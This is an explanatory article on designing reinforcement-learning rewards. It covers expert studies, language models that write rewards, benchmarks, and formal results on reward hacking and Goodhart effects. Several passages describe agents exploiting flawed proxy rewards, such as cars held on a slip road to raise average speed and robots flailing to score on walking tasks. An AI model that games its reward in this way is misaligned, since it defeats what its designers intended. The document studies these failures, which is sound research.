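Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on simulated pandemic regulation, insulin dosing and highway traffic, using two known reward functions as targets in each. They scored the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on 500 simulator runs. With 2,000 noisy preferences derived from the target reward, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic targets and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin targets. The score on the second insulin target fell from 0.71 to 0.07 when EARS used raw sensor variables instead of designed features. EARS needed no more preferences than methods that learned from real runs, and sometimes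 fewer.

In a second experiment, a language model labelled the pairs after reading a description like one a careful person might write. On the first insulin target, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the whole reward from the same description scored 0.27. EARS did worse than this simpler method on one of the traffic targets.

The experiment with derived preferences is less independent of the simulator than it appears. The target rewards apply to real transitions, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to build a labeller for imagined runs, and they fitted it to the same 500 runs on which they later scored EARS. The experiment with written descriptions avoids this problem. They did not train agents on the finished rewards in either experiment because they thought it would take too many resources, so the scores measure how well the rewards rank runs, not what an agent would learn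 from them.

No person labelled any of the pairs. At ten seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take about five and a half hours. Some of the imagined runs may also be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such runs sensibly. They propose a study with domain experts to find out.

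## How are reward functions designed in practice, and do they produce the intended behaviour?

Most designers find out whether a reward works by training an agent on it. In the usual process, as Knox describes it, a designer writes a reward, picks a learning algorithm and trains an agent, then changes the reward and trains again if the agent's behaviour looks wrong. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Knox also received descriptions of how the rewards in eight driving papers were designed, and all eight used trial and error.

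Many researchers never have to design a reward function. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most studies report results on established benchmarks, which come with a ready-made reward. In a real application, the choice of reward can decide whether the project succeeds.

### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design a reward function for Hungry-Thirsty. This is the grid task with food and water that practitioners later used to try out the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's score is the number of steps when it isn't hungry. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

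The task has an obvious correct reward, 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97 per cent of participants shaped their rewards, for example by adding a bonus for not being thirsty.

Booth and colleagues checked the submissions by computing a near-optimal policy for each reward and comparing its score with that of a policy computed from the correct reward. The task fits on a four-by-four or six-by-six grid. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 experts' rewards passed. With them in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53 per cent of the experts had misstated the task.

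One participant's reward was −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. This ranking of states looks sensible, but in the worst layout of the smaller grid, where food and water are nine steps apart, it leads the agent to stay at the water and never eat. Staying there hungry earns about 0.5 per step. If the agent goes to eat, it earns 1 per step until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, and then −0.05 per step on the walk back. Compared with staying, it gains about 4.5 by eating and loses about 5 on the walk back. On most trips it would also get thirsty before reaching the food. When the food is three steps away, the agent loses only about 1.7 on the walk back, so the trip is worthwhile.

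Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to a habit of choosing rewards by ranking how good each state is, which 83 per cent of participants did. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. The participant with the reward above chose it despite having said aloud that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food.

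### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

A designer who revises a reward until one algorithm learns well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. To measure it, they trained a simple learning algorithm, Q-learning, on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, ranked the rewards by the agents' scores, and repeated this with other settings. The rankings were barely correlated, with Kendall's tau between 0.04 and 0.12.

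The low correlations are partly unsurprising, because three of the four comparisons changed the discount factor, which can change the optimal policy. But the correlation was just as low, at 0.11, when only the learning rate changed, which does not affect which policy is optimal. In a further test, the researchers trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that the participants had written at some point and that were correct in the easy layout. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these rewards, the DDQN algorithm spent about 232,000 of a million training steps without hunger, while A2C spent 107 steps. Thirty more runs of each algorithm confirmed that the difference was significant.

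The participants also overfitted, by the study's definition. Twenty-two of them had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68 per cent) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One had tried a reward that scored about 138,000 with DDQN and then submitted one that scored about 1,000.

The 68 per cent figure probably overstates how often this matters. "Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 steps, or 2 per cent of the training time, and a participant with three discarded rewards had nine chances to be counted. Nobody had asked the participants for a reward that works with every algorithm. Booth and colleagues also point out that they studied only one task, chosen because its true score is known.

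### More capable agents

In an earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined what happens under a flawed reward as the agent improves. They used four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic regulation, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards that differed from the true reward in known ways. Some gave a consideration too little weight, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in too small an area. They then trained agents on the proxies, using neural networks that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and recorded the true reward.

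With five of the nine proxy rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward. With four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

One proxy reward was the average speed of all cars where a slip road joins a motorway, although the true aim was short journeys. Small networks merged the cars they controlled, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road. Suppose ten cars are driving at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 25, the average speed is 25. If it stays on the slip road, its passengers never arrive, but the average is higher, at 300/11, or about 27.

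An engineer who tested this reward on a small network would have seen traffic flowing well and approved the reward. For the other proxies, comparing the two rewards on sampled runs might not have helped, because the rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even where the agent exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested performed close to chance on at least one task.

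The flaws were deliberate, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The sudden drops are the more useful finding, because a designer who sees performance improve with each larger network gets no warning of them.

### Language models that write the reward

From 2023 on, researchers began to hand the loop to language models. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the source code of the simulator, without its reward, and asked for a reward function as a Python program. One run of Eureka works as follows:

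1. The model writes 16 candidate rewards.
2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function, such as the rate of success at the task, scores the policies, and the best candidate survives.
4. The model receives that candidate with a summary of how each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

After five rounds, Eureka returns the best reward function it has found. Its reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks.

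Eureka made five such runs for each task, so it could train up to 400 policies before choosing a reward. It chose the winner using the same score on which it beat the experts. This result shows that the search is good at raising a given score, which is useful when an agent can't learn from the score directly. The owner still has to supply a fitness function that expresses what she wants.

Other methods replace the fitness function with a person's judgement. In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a person watches videos of the trained agent and comments in ordinary language, without seeing any code. When a four-legged robot was asked to lie down, it did so the wrong way up. After a comment about which way the torso should face, the language model wrote a new reward that fixed this. Checking the first reward against the instruction could not have found the fault, because the instruction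 didn't mention orientation. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, rewards the model wrote without such comments did about as well as experts' rewards, or better.

According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), REvolve has people choose the better video from each pair and turns their choices into ratings like those of chess players. It keeps several groups of promising reward functions, while Eureka keeps only the best one. Another method, RDA, relies on a vision-language model, which can interpret images, instead of human judgments. The model uses frames from each run to rate how far the agent completed each part of the task.

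### Screening candidates before training

Training a policy takes far longer than writing a reward function, so some methods discard candidate functions before training. The simplest check is to run the code. Xie and colleagues found that returning error messages to the language model cut the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to almost zero.

A method called CARD also checks the content of a reward. It stores runs from earlier rounds and trains an agent on a new reward only if that reward gives the successful runs more than the failed ones. This automates Knox's comparison of runs that everyone ranks the same way, but it distinguishes only success from failure. The delivery robot's reward with a step cost of 2 would pass because it gives 8 or 2 for a delivery and −52 or −58 for a breakdown. Its optimal policy still takes the short route and fails the specification.

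*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a test of another screen, which required each candidate reward function to give an expert's demonstration more reward than a random policy. It rejected none of about 600 candidates. Current language models evidently don't write reward functions with errors this crude, so a screen that catches only those errors adds nothing.

### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

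The same paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark for finding out which of these methods work best, since their inventors had tested them with different language models, learning algorithms and tasks. BIRD expresses each method as a list of settings for one shared program. The paper compares Eureka, REvolve, RDA, CARD, RF-Agent and R\*.

The comparison covers 21 tasks from four collections. In Meta-World, a robot arm opens drawers and presses buttons; in MuJoCo, simple simulated bodies run or balance; in Assistax, a robot cares for a patient; and in HumanoidBench, a humanoid robot walks and crawls. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards in every method. Each search except CARD trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, for the same number of steps on a given collection. CARD trains one policy per round, so it used about a tenth of the training the others did, and it ran only on Meta-World and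 MuJoCo.

REvolve did best overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. The other methods had no consistent ranking. BIRD's version of REvolve replaced human preferences with the benchmark's own reward or success signal, so the result supports REvolve's search method but provides little evidence about the value of human preferences.

The paper then switched 30 individual design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD, on nine tasks. Four of them clearly helped:

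- judging each candidate by the version of its policy that earned the most of the candidate's own reward during training, which may not be the last version;
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model;
- ranking candidates by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of its work.

The other 26 choices, including tips on reward engineering and keeping a population of 16 survivors, had no clear benefit. With 30 intervals at 95 per cent confidence, about one choice would seem to help or harm by luck alone, so one of the four that appeared to help may not. The paper also tested 24 configurations based on RDA and combined the choices that did well. The two resulting methods ranked first and second overall, even when the tasks used to develop them were excluded.

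Further rounds of revision improved the policies but did not bring the rewards closer to those supplied with the benchmarks, which the paper calls reference rewards. The paper measured this with the EPIC distance on four methods. Across 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in one case and rose in ten. A smaller distance also did not predict a better score. Like the participants in Hungry-Thirsty, the language model was finding rewards that an algorithm learns well from.

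### What two people saw in the videos

A policy can score highly without behaving as intended, so two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated how fully the agent completed the task and, except on MuJoCo, how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched what they expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

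| Collection | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. They saw the robot's arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot, so the benchmark score probably contains information that the videos lack.

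On HumanoidBench, the score was too generous. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, but the robots flailed as they moved forward and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports two hand-written policies that earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. The reference reward therefore fails to describe walking and crawling, and a method that maximises it perfectly would have the same fault.

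Unnatural behaviour isn't always a failure, since an owner who only wants a parcel moved may not care how the robot walks. But one policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on its reference reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That reward was missing a requirement that any patient would insist on.

The videos are also a problem for methods that use a vision-language model as the judge. On poor policies, Claude Opus 5's scores were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters' were, but on the best policies its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42. It also scored clips in which the camera view hid the outcome, and people discovered this fault only when they looked at the clips and had them rendered again.

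This part of the study is small. Both raters knew its purpose, and they agreed much more closely on completion (a correlation of 0.83) than on naturalness (0.54). Only two tasks came from HumanoidBench, and the 95 per cent interval for the Assistax correlation runs from 0 to 0.76. The paper didn't vary the language models and tested nothing outside robotics. Still, the finding about the nine policies needs little statistical support, because the two hand-written policies are enough to show that the reward can be earned without walking.

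### What the designer has approved

This loop comes closest to verification when a person or program evaluates the trained agent and accepts it. That tests only one policy, but the reward that produced it is accepted too, although nobody has examined what other policies that reward might produce.

Suppose the delivery owner sets the step cost at 2, which makes the short route optimal, but training stops early and leaves the robot on the long route. She watches 59 deliveries without a breakdown, which is good evidence that this robot meets her specification, and records the reward as a success. The next year, an engineer retrains the robot with a better algorithm, and it takes the short route and breaks down on one delivery in ten.

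A reward function that works under some test conditions can also fail when those conditions change. At least 11 of the 30 reward functions in the study by Booth and colleagues were correct with food and water in adjacent corners but wrong with them in opposite corners. The program drew a new layout for each training run, and a third of the possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners. If all layouts were equally likely, a participant who trained three agents, the minimum allowed, had a 30 per cent chance of never seeing an opposite-corner layout.

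Automated search adds a difficulty of its own, because it picks the best of many results. Imagine 40 candidate rewards that all produce a robot on the short route, and a program that tests each robot on 20 deliveries. Any one of them has a 12 per cent chance of a perfect record. The chance that at least one of the 40 has a perfect record is

$$1 - (1 - 0.9^{20})^{40} \approx 0.994$$

so the search will almost certainly report a flawless robot, though none of them meets the specification. The owner can avoid this by testing the winner again on fresh runs. Ma and colleagues went a step further and trained five new policies on each final reward before reporting its score. This does provide some evidence about the reward, but only in combination with the algorithm and settings they used.

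Training on the same reward with other algorithms, larger networks and different layouts would give broader evidence but take more computation. The quick calculations on the reward itself should come first, since they would have exposed the bad step penalty before anyone trained a robot.

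## Why can an agent misbehave when the optimal policy for its reward is correct?

Calculations on a reward function can show that its optimal policy takes the long route, but not whether training will reach that policy or whether the same reward will still lead to good behaviour at another site.

### Stopping just short of the optimum

Take the delivery robot with weights (100, 0, −1), which gives breaking no weight but passes the alignment test at the depot. By its own reward the routes earn

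$$\text{long: } 99 - 4 = 95 \qquad \text{short: } 90 - 1 = 89$$

A robot that ends its training on the short route fails the specification. By the owner's reward it scores 3 instead of 5.4, a loss of 44 per cent. By its own reward it is within 7 per cent of the best possible score, which many engineers would call a success. The robot fails even if it takes the short route only some of the time, as long as it does so more than four times in nine. At that threshold, its score by its own reward has dropped by less than 3 per cent.

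Such percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. If delivering earns 0 and breaking earns −100, the ranking of all runs that leave the depot stays the same, but the long route then earns −5 and the short one −11. An engineer who hears that an agent reached 93 per cent of the optimum should ask what difference the other 7 per cent would have made to the outcome.

Training can end on the short route by bad luck alone. Suppose the robot tries each route 20 times and keeps the one with the higher average reward. The short route has the higher average whenever it breaks the robot no more often than the long one, which has a probability of about 18 per cent. Training on the owner's own reward would not help, because the short route would have the higher average also about 18 per cent of the time, and the two routes would tie in another 27 per cent of cases.

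### Rewards that never disagree

Since training may stop anywhere, one might want a reward that is safe to increase from any starting point. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this wish into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

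where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and no change of policy can raise one return while lowering the other.

The owner's reward and the weights (100, 0, −1) are a hackable pair, although both make the long route optimal. If the robot stops taking the short route and instead waits four steps before taking the long one, its own return rises from 89 to 91, but the owner's return falls from 3 to 1.4.

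One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. Ignoring small differences in value can also make a reward hackable, but doesn't always. A reward of 1 for every room is unhackable when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It is hackable when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together but earns less reward.

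The safe cases stop being safe once the robot may act at random. Under the reward that leaves out the kitchen, for example, a policy that always cleans the attic and the kitchen has a true return of 2 and a training return of 1. A second policy cleans the whole house with probability 7/12 and otherwise does nothing, for a true return of 3 × 7/12 = 1.75 and a training return of 2 × 7/12, or about 1.17. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the training return but lowers the true one.

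The general argument for policies that can toss such a coin follows the same steps. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, meaning that neither gives every policy the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. For any given policy, choosing the best policy with some probability α and the worst otherwise gives the same return under the first reward. Some probability β does the same under the second. If α and β differed, a probability halfway between them would give a higher return than the given policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the rewards would be hackable. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

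An agent whose policy depends only on the current state can't choose between policies at random at the start and stick to the choice. For these agents, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Stochastic policies fill a solid region in the space of these frequencies. If two weighted sums never move in opposite directions within a solid region, either they rank all its points alike or one of them is constant. So over all stochastic policies, every unhackable pair of rewards is either equivalent or trivial. The same holds for the policies within any fixed distance of the optimum, however small, because these also fill a solid region. The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies. For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, some unhackable pair is neither trivial nor equivalent.

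Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability may be too strict. It covers policies that score badly on the specified reward but well on the true objective, as well as the reverse. A dishwashing robot's reward therefore counts as hackable if some policy that washes no dishes would solve climate change, although a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

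*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive and proposes another. It requires the training reward to correlate with the true reward on what a reference policy does. Reward hacking occurs if the optimal policy for that training reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy tosses a coin to choose between the two routes, which is worth 4.2 to the owner. The weights (100, 0, −1) lead to the long route, worth 5.4, so no hacking occurs. The reward with a step cost of 2 leads to the short route, worth 3, so hacking occurs, even though that reward is exactly 1 below the owner's at every step and therefore correlates with it perfectly within each run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves that its repaired rewards avoid hacking, because their optimal policies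 do at least as well as the reference policy. Like the older definitions of alignment, this one concerns optimal policies, so it guarantees nothing about an agent that does not reach the optimal policy.

### Training past the best point

Training may also reach a good policy and then move on to a worse one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains geometrically how this happens to agents.

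A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies of its actions in each state. The set of all policies is then a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Since the return is a weighted sum of the coordinates, a reward defines a direction, and training moves the point as fast as possible in that direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees from the training reward's, the true return rises at first. When the point reaches a face of the polytope, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true return.

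We can show this in two dimensions with the delivery robot. Suppose it chooses once between the short route, the long route and staying at the depot for good. Its policy is then three probabilities that add up to 1, which we can plot as a point in a triangle. Training starts from the centre of the triangle with a step cost of 2, so the options earn 2, 1.4 and 0 respectively.

| Stage of training | Short | Long | Stay | Return in training | Owner's return |
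|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 2.80 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.75 | 3.99 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At first, the robot increases its reward by staying at the depot less often, which also raises the owner's return. Once it never stays there, it can increase its reward further only by replacing long routes with short ones, which lowers the owner's return.

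If the reward were aligned, the last row would also be the best one for the owner, so any fall before it would be temporary. A misaligned reward is dangerous when someone believes it is aligned, because the early stages of training seem to confirm that belief.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards, and training stops at the first policy πᵢ for which

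$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert MR \rVert$$

Here J is the return in training, η is the point that represents a policy, and ‖MR‖ is the fastest rate at which the return can rise inside the polytope. The rule stops training when J rises so slowly per unit of distance that the return under some reward within the angle θ of the training reward might be falling.

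Along the edge of the triangle, the return rises at 29 per cent of the fastest rate, and 0.29 is the sine of 17 degrees. If the owner allows for an angle of more than 17 degrees, the rule stops the robot at the edge, with a return of 3.99. The true angle is about 43 degrees, but if she trusts her reward too much and enters 10 degrees, the rule lets the robot continue to the short route. Even at the edge, the robot delivers with a probability of only about 0.94, so it avoids the fall but still fails the specification.

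Caution can also lower the return. If she had trained the robot on her own reward and entered 43 degrees, the rule would have stopped it at a return of 4.54 instead of 5.4.

To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, each with a randomly drawn true reward and ten training rewards at increasing distances from it. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of about 30,400 cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often a designer's reward will fail, because it counts falls of any size and nobody chose these rewards with a purpose. It does show that the effect occurs without contrived examples. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The angle was known in these tests, but a designer would have to estimate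 it, and if her bound is too low, the rule is no longer guaranteed to prevent a fall.

### Small errors in a learned reward

Engineers usually judge a reward learned from data by its average error on similar data. That average can be low even when the error in a rare case is large enough to change the optimal policy. Suppose the data come from a robot that takes the short route once in 1,000 runs. The learned reward is correct for the long route but assigns 13 to the short one instead of 3. Its average error is only 0.01, but its optimal policy takes the short route and loses 2.4.

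Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). For given data, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error still produces a policy with high regret. The depot example illustrates both results. If the data contain the short route with frequency f, an average error below 2.4f cannot reverse the order of the two routes. When f is one in 1,000, the error must be below 0.0024 to rule out a reversal, and this limit shrinks as f does. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when training penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy.

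Other measures of quality have the same weakness. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different amounts of overoptimisation, the loss that follows from training too hard on an imperfect reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied learned rewards that fail when reused to train a new agent from scratch. In such cases, the original agent's success is poor evidence for the reward, as with hand-written rewards that suit only one algorithm.

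### A new environment

Suppose training worked perfectly, and the robot with weights (100, 0, −1) always takes the long route. The owner moves it to a second site with two routes of two steps each. On route A, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and otherwise breaks. On route B, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns safely with the parcel.

| Route | Owner's return | Robot's return |
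|---|---|---|
| A: goal 0.95, broken 0.05 | 5 | 93 |
| B: goal 0.9, safe return 0.1 | 7 | 88 |

The robot takes A, although B is better by the owner's reward. Nothing at the depot could have revealed this, because only the sum of the goal reward g and the breakdown penalty b affected the choice of route there. Here a third outcome is possible, and the difference between the routes is

$$0.05\,(g - b)$$

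which is positive for the robot's weights and negative for the owner's.

The robot's choice, A, meets the 0.95 requirement in her specification, but B does not. She wrote the specification for a site where every failed delivery meant a broken robot, and she now has to decide whether losing deliveries or losing robots is worse.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot should handle such cases by treating its reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as its definition. In their example, a designer writes a reward for reaching a target, with a preference for dirt paths over grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she never thinks of penalising it. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into any lava it meets. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so the robot should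 consider that reward just as likely to be what she meant.

They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols, if w* are the weights she has in mind and w̃ the ones she writes down,

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot \text{expected return, by } w^*, \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde{w} \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

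where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a probability for every possible w*.

For the delivery robot, any weights with g + b = 100 and a step cost of 1 make the long route 6 points better than the short one. These weights all explain the designer's choice equally well, so the robot can't distinguish (100, 0, −1) from (10, −90, −1). If it assumes that deliveries aren't penalized and breakdowns aren't rewarded, it can only narrow g to between 0 and 100. With these weights, route A at the second site is worth g − 7 and route B is worth 0.9g − 2.

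Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among the plausible rewards. Route A could be worth as little as −7 and route B as little as −2, so the robot takes B, as the owner would want. But this choice depends on what counts as zero. If the robot measures both routes against the long route at the depot, which is worth g − 5, A is always 2 worse and B may be up to 7 worse, so the robot takes A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this dependence, and in their preliminary comparison a baseline taken from the training environment worked best. At the second site, that baseline makes the robot avoid a safe return, because no run at the depot ended that way.

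The maps used to test the method had 5 per cent lava, while the training map had none. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it avoided the lava reliably. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about the lava cells, the robot coped by heading for a target that both recognised. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers per cell and had no feature for lava. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because it classified some lava cells as targets.

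The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it requires the robot to solve many planning problems. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines such questions with cautious planning. At the second site, the robot would only need to ask whether the owner would accept one more breakdown for one more delivery.

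### Rewards too sparse to learn from

A reward that matches an objective exactly may give an agent almost nothing to learn from. Booth and colleagues point out that such rewards are often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If a robot must make twenty correct turns in a row, each a choice between two exits, it will succeed by chance about once in a million runs. Until its first success, every run earns 0, so the robot can't learn from the reward which turns are correct.

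Potential-based shaping can help without changing the optimal policy, if the designer knows what progress looks like. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that changes the specification instead. AutoSpec works with a language called SpectRL, in which the user combines tasks of the form "reach this region while staying within that one". The tasks form a graph in which each node is a region of states and each edge is a task. A run succeeds if it follows a path from the first node to the last.

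Suppose the delivery robot must go to a storeroom and then to the goal, and the storeroom has a pit the robot can't climb out of. A specification that accepts any point in the storeroom is logically correct, but a robot that learns to reach the nearest point may end up in the pit and be unable to reach the goal. Ambadkar and colleagues use a similar trap in an environment of nine rooms.

AutoSpec first trains a policy for each edge. If a policy succeeds less often than a threshold p that the user has chosen, the program samples runs and tries four repairs in order:

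1. It shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and removes from the safe region the area where runs went wrong.
2. It adds a waypoint between the two regions.
3. It removes from the starting region the points from which runs failed, which here would exclude the pit.
4. It looks for another path to the target through regions already in the graph.

AutoSpec keeps the first repair that lifts the success rate above p and retrains the policies. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. A proof that a policy meets the refined specification with probability 0.95 therefore also shows that it meets the original with probability at least 0.95. In their experiments, agents learned from refined specifications where existing methods had failed with the original ones.

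The proof works in only one direction, so a refined specification may exclude runs that the owner would have accepted, including better ones than any the program sampled. The threshold also applies to each edge separately. If the robot reaches the storeroom with probability 0.95 and then the goal with probability 0.95, it completes the whole task with a probability of only about 0.90. A refinement also keeps every omission in the original specification, such as a missing requirement about pedestrians.

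### When a different reward works better

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) argues that a reward that departs from the designer's objective can be the best one to give an agent. It separates the designer's measure of success, called fitness, from the reward inside the agent, and defines the optimal reward as the one that leads a given agent to the highest expected fitness over a range of environments. The definition does not require the reward to resemble fitness.

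In a search of 3,240 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, a grid with food and water where fitness counts the steps without hunger, the best reward penalised thirst slightly, by 0.04 when the agent was hungry, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward that beat the best purely hunger-based one had such a penalty, but too large a penalty kept the agent at the water. The obvious reward, 1 for every step without hunger, did very poorly. But the algorithms that Booth and colleagues used could all learn from it, so the failure depended as much on the particular learner and its settings as on the reward.

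In a second experiment, the agent could get food only by opening boxes, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions favoured opening boxes. An agent trained with that reward function practised opening the boxes while they were empty and was ready when food appeared.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain when changing an agent's reward helps. They gave agents different limitations and searched for the reward under which each agent ate the most worms. In one test, the agent could see the worm only when standing on it. In another, it could not tell two places in a dark room apart, and in a third, its model of the environment left out the effect of a strong wind.

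| Limitation | Worms per 1,000 steps, designer's reward | Best internal reward | Much less limited or near-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Wind missing from its model | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

With the designer's reward, the first agent did worse than random movement, which found 6 worms per 1,000 steps. The best internal reward gave far more weight to actions the agent had not taken recently than to eating. In the dark room, the agent trained on the designer's reward kept going in and out by the same door. The best reward there made the agent avoid places where its predictions were poor and walk around. A rounded version of the rewards for the dark room and the wind worked well in both.

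A further experiment varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. An agent that planned eight steps ahead could always find the worm, and no internal reward improved on the designer's. An agent that could not plan at all also gained nothing from a different internal reward. Agents in between gained much from one, sometimes as much as from planning two more steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

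The delivery robot has a simple version of this problem if it plans only three steps ahead. Under the owner's reward, the short route totals 3. The long route takes four steps, so the robot counts three step penalties but not the outcome, for a total of −3. It therefore takes the short route, even though its reward is exactly the same as the owner's. Adding a bonus of 3 for each of the first three steps on the long route raises that route's total to 6, and the robot delivers safely.

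The same bonus can make a better planner fail. If the robot can turn back to the depot after the first step of the long route, it gains 1 from each round trip, which creates the same loop as unsafe shaping. After one step along the route, a robot that plans five steps ahead calculates 12.4 for going on and 13.4 for turning back, repeating the first step and then going on, so it turns back every time and never delivers.

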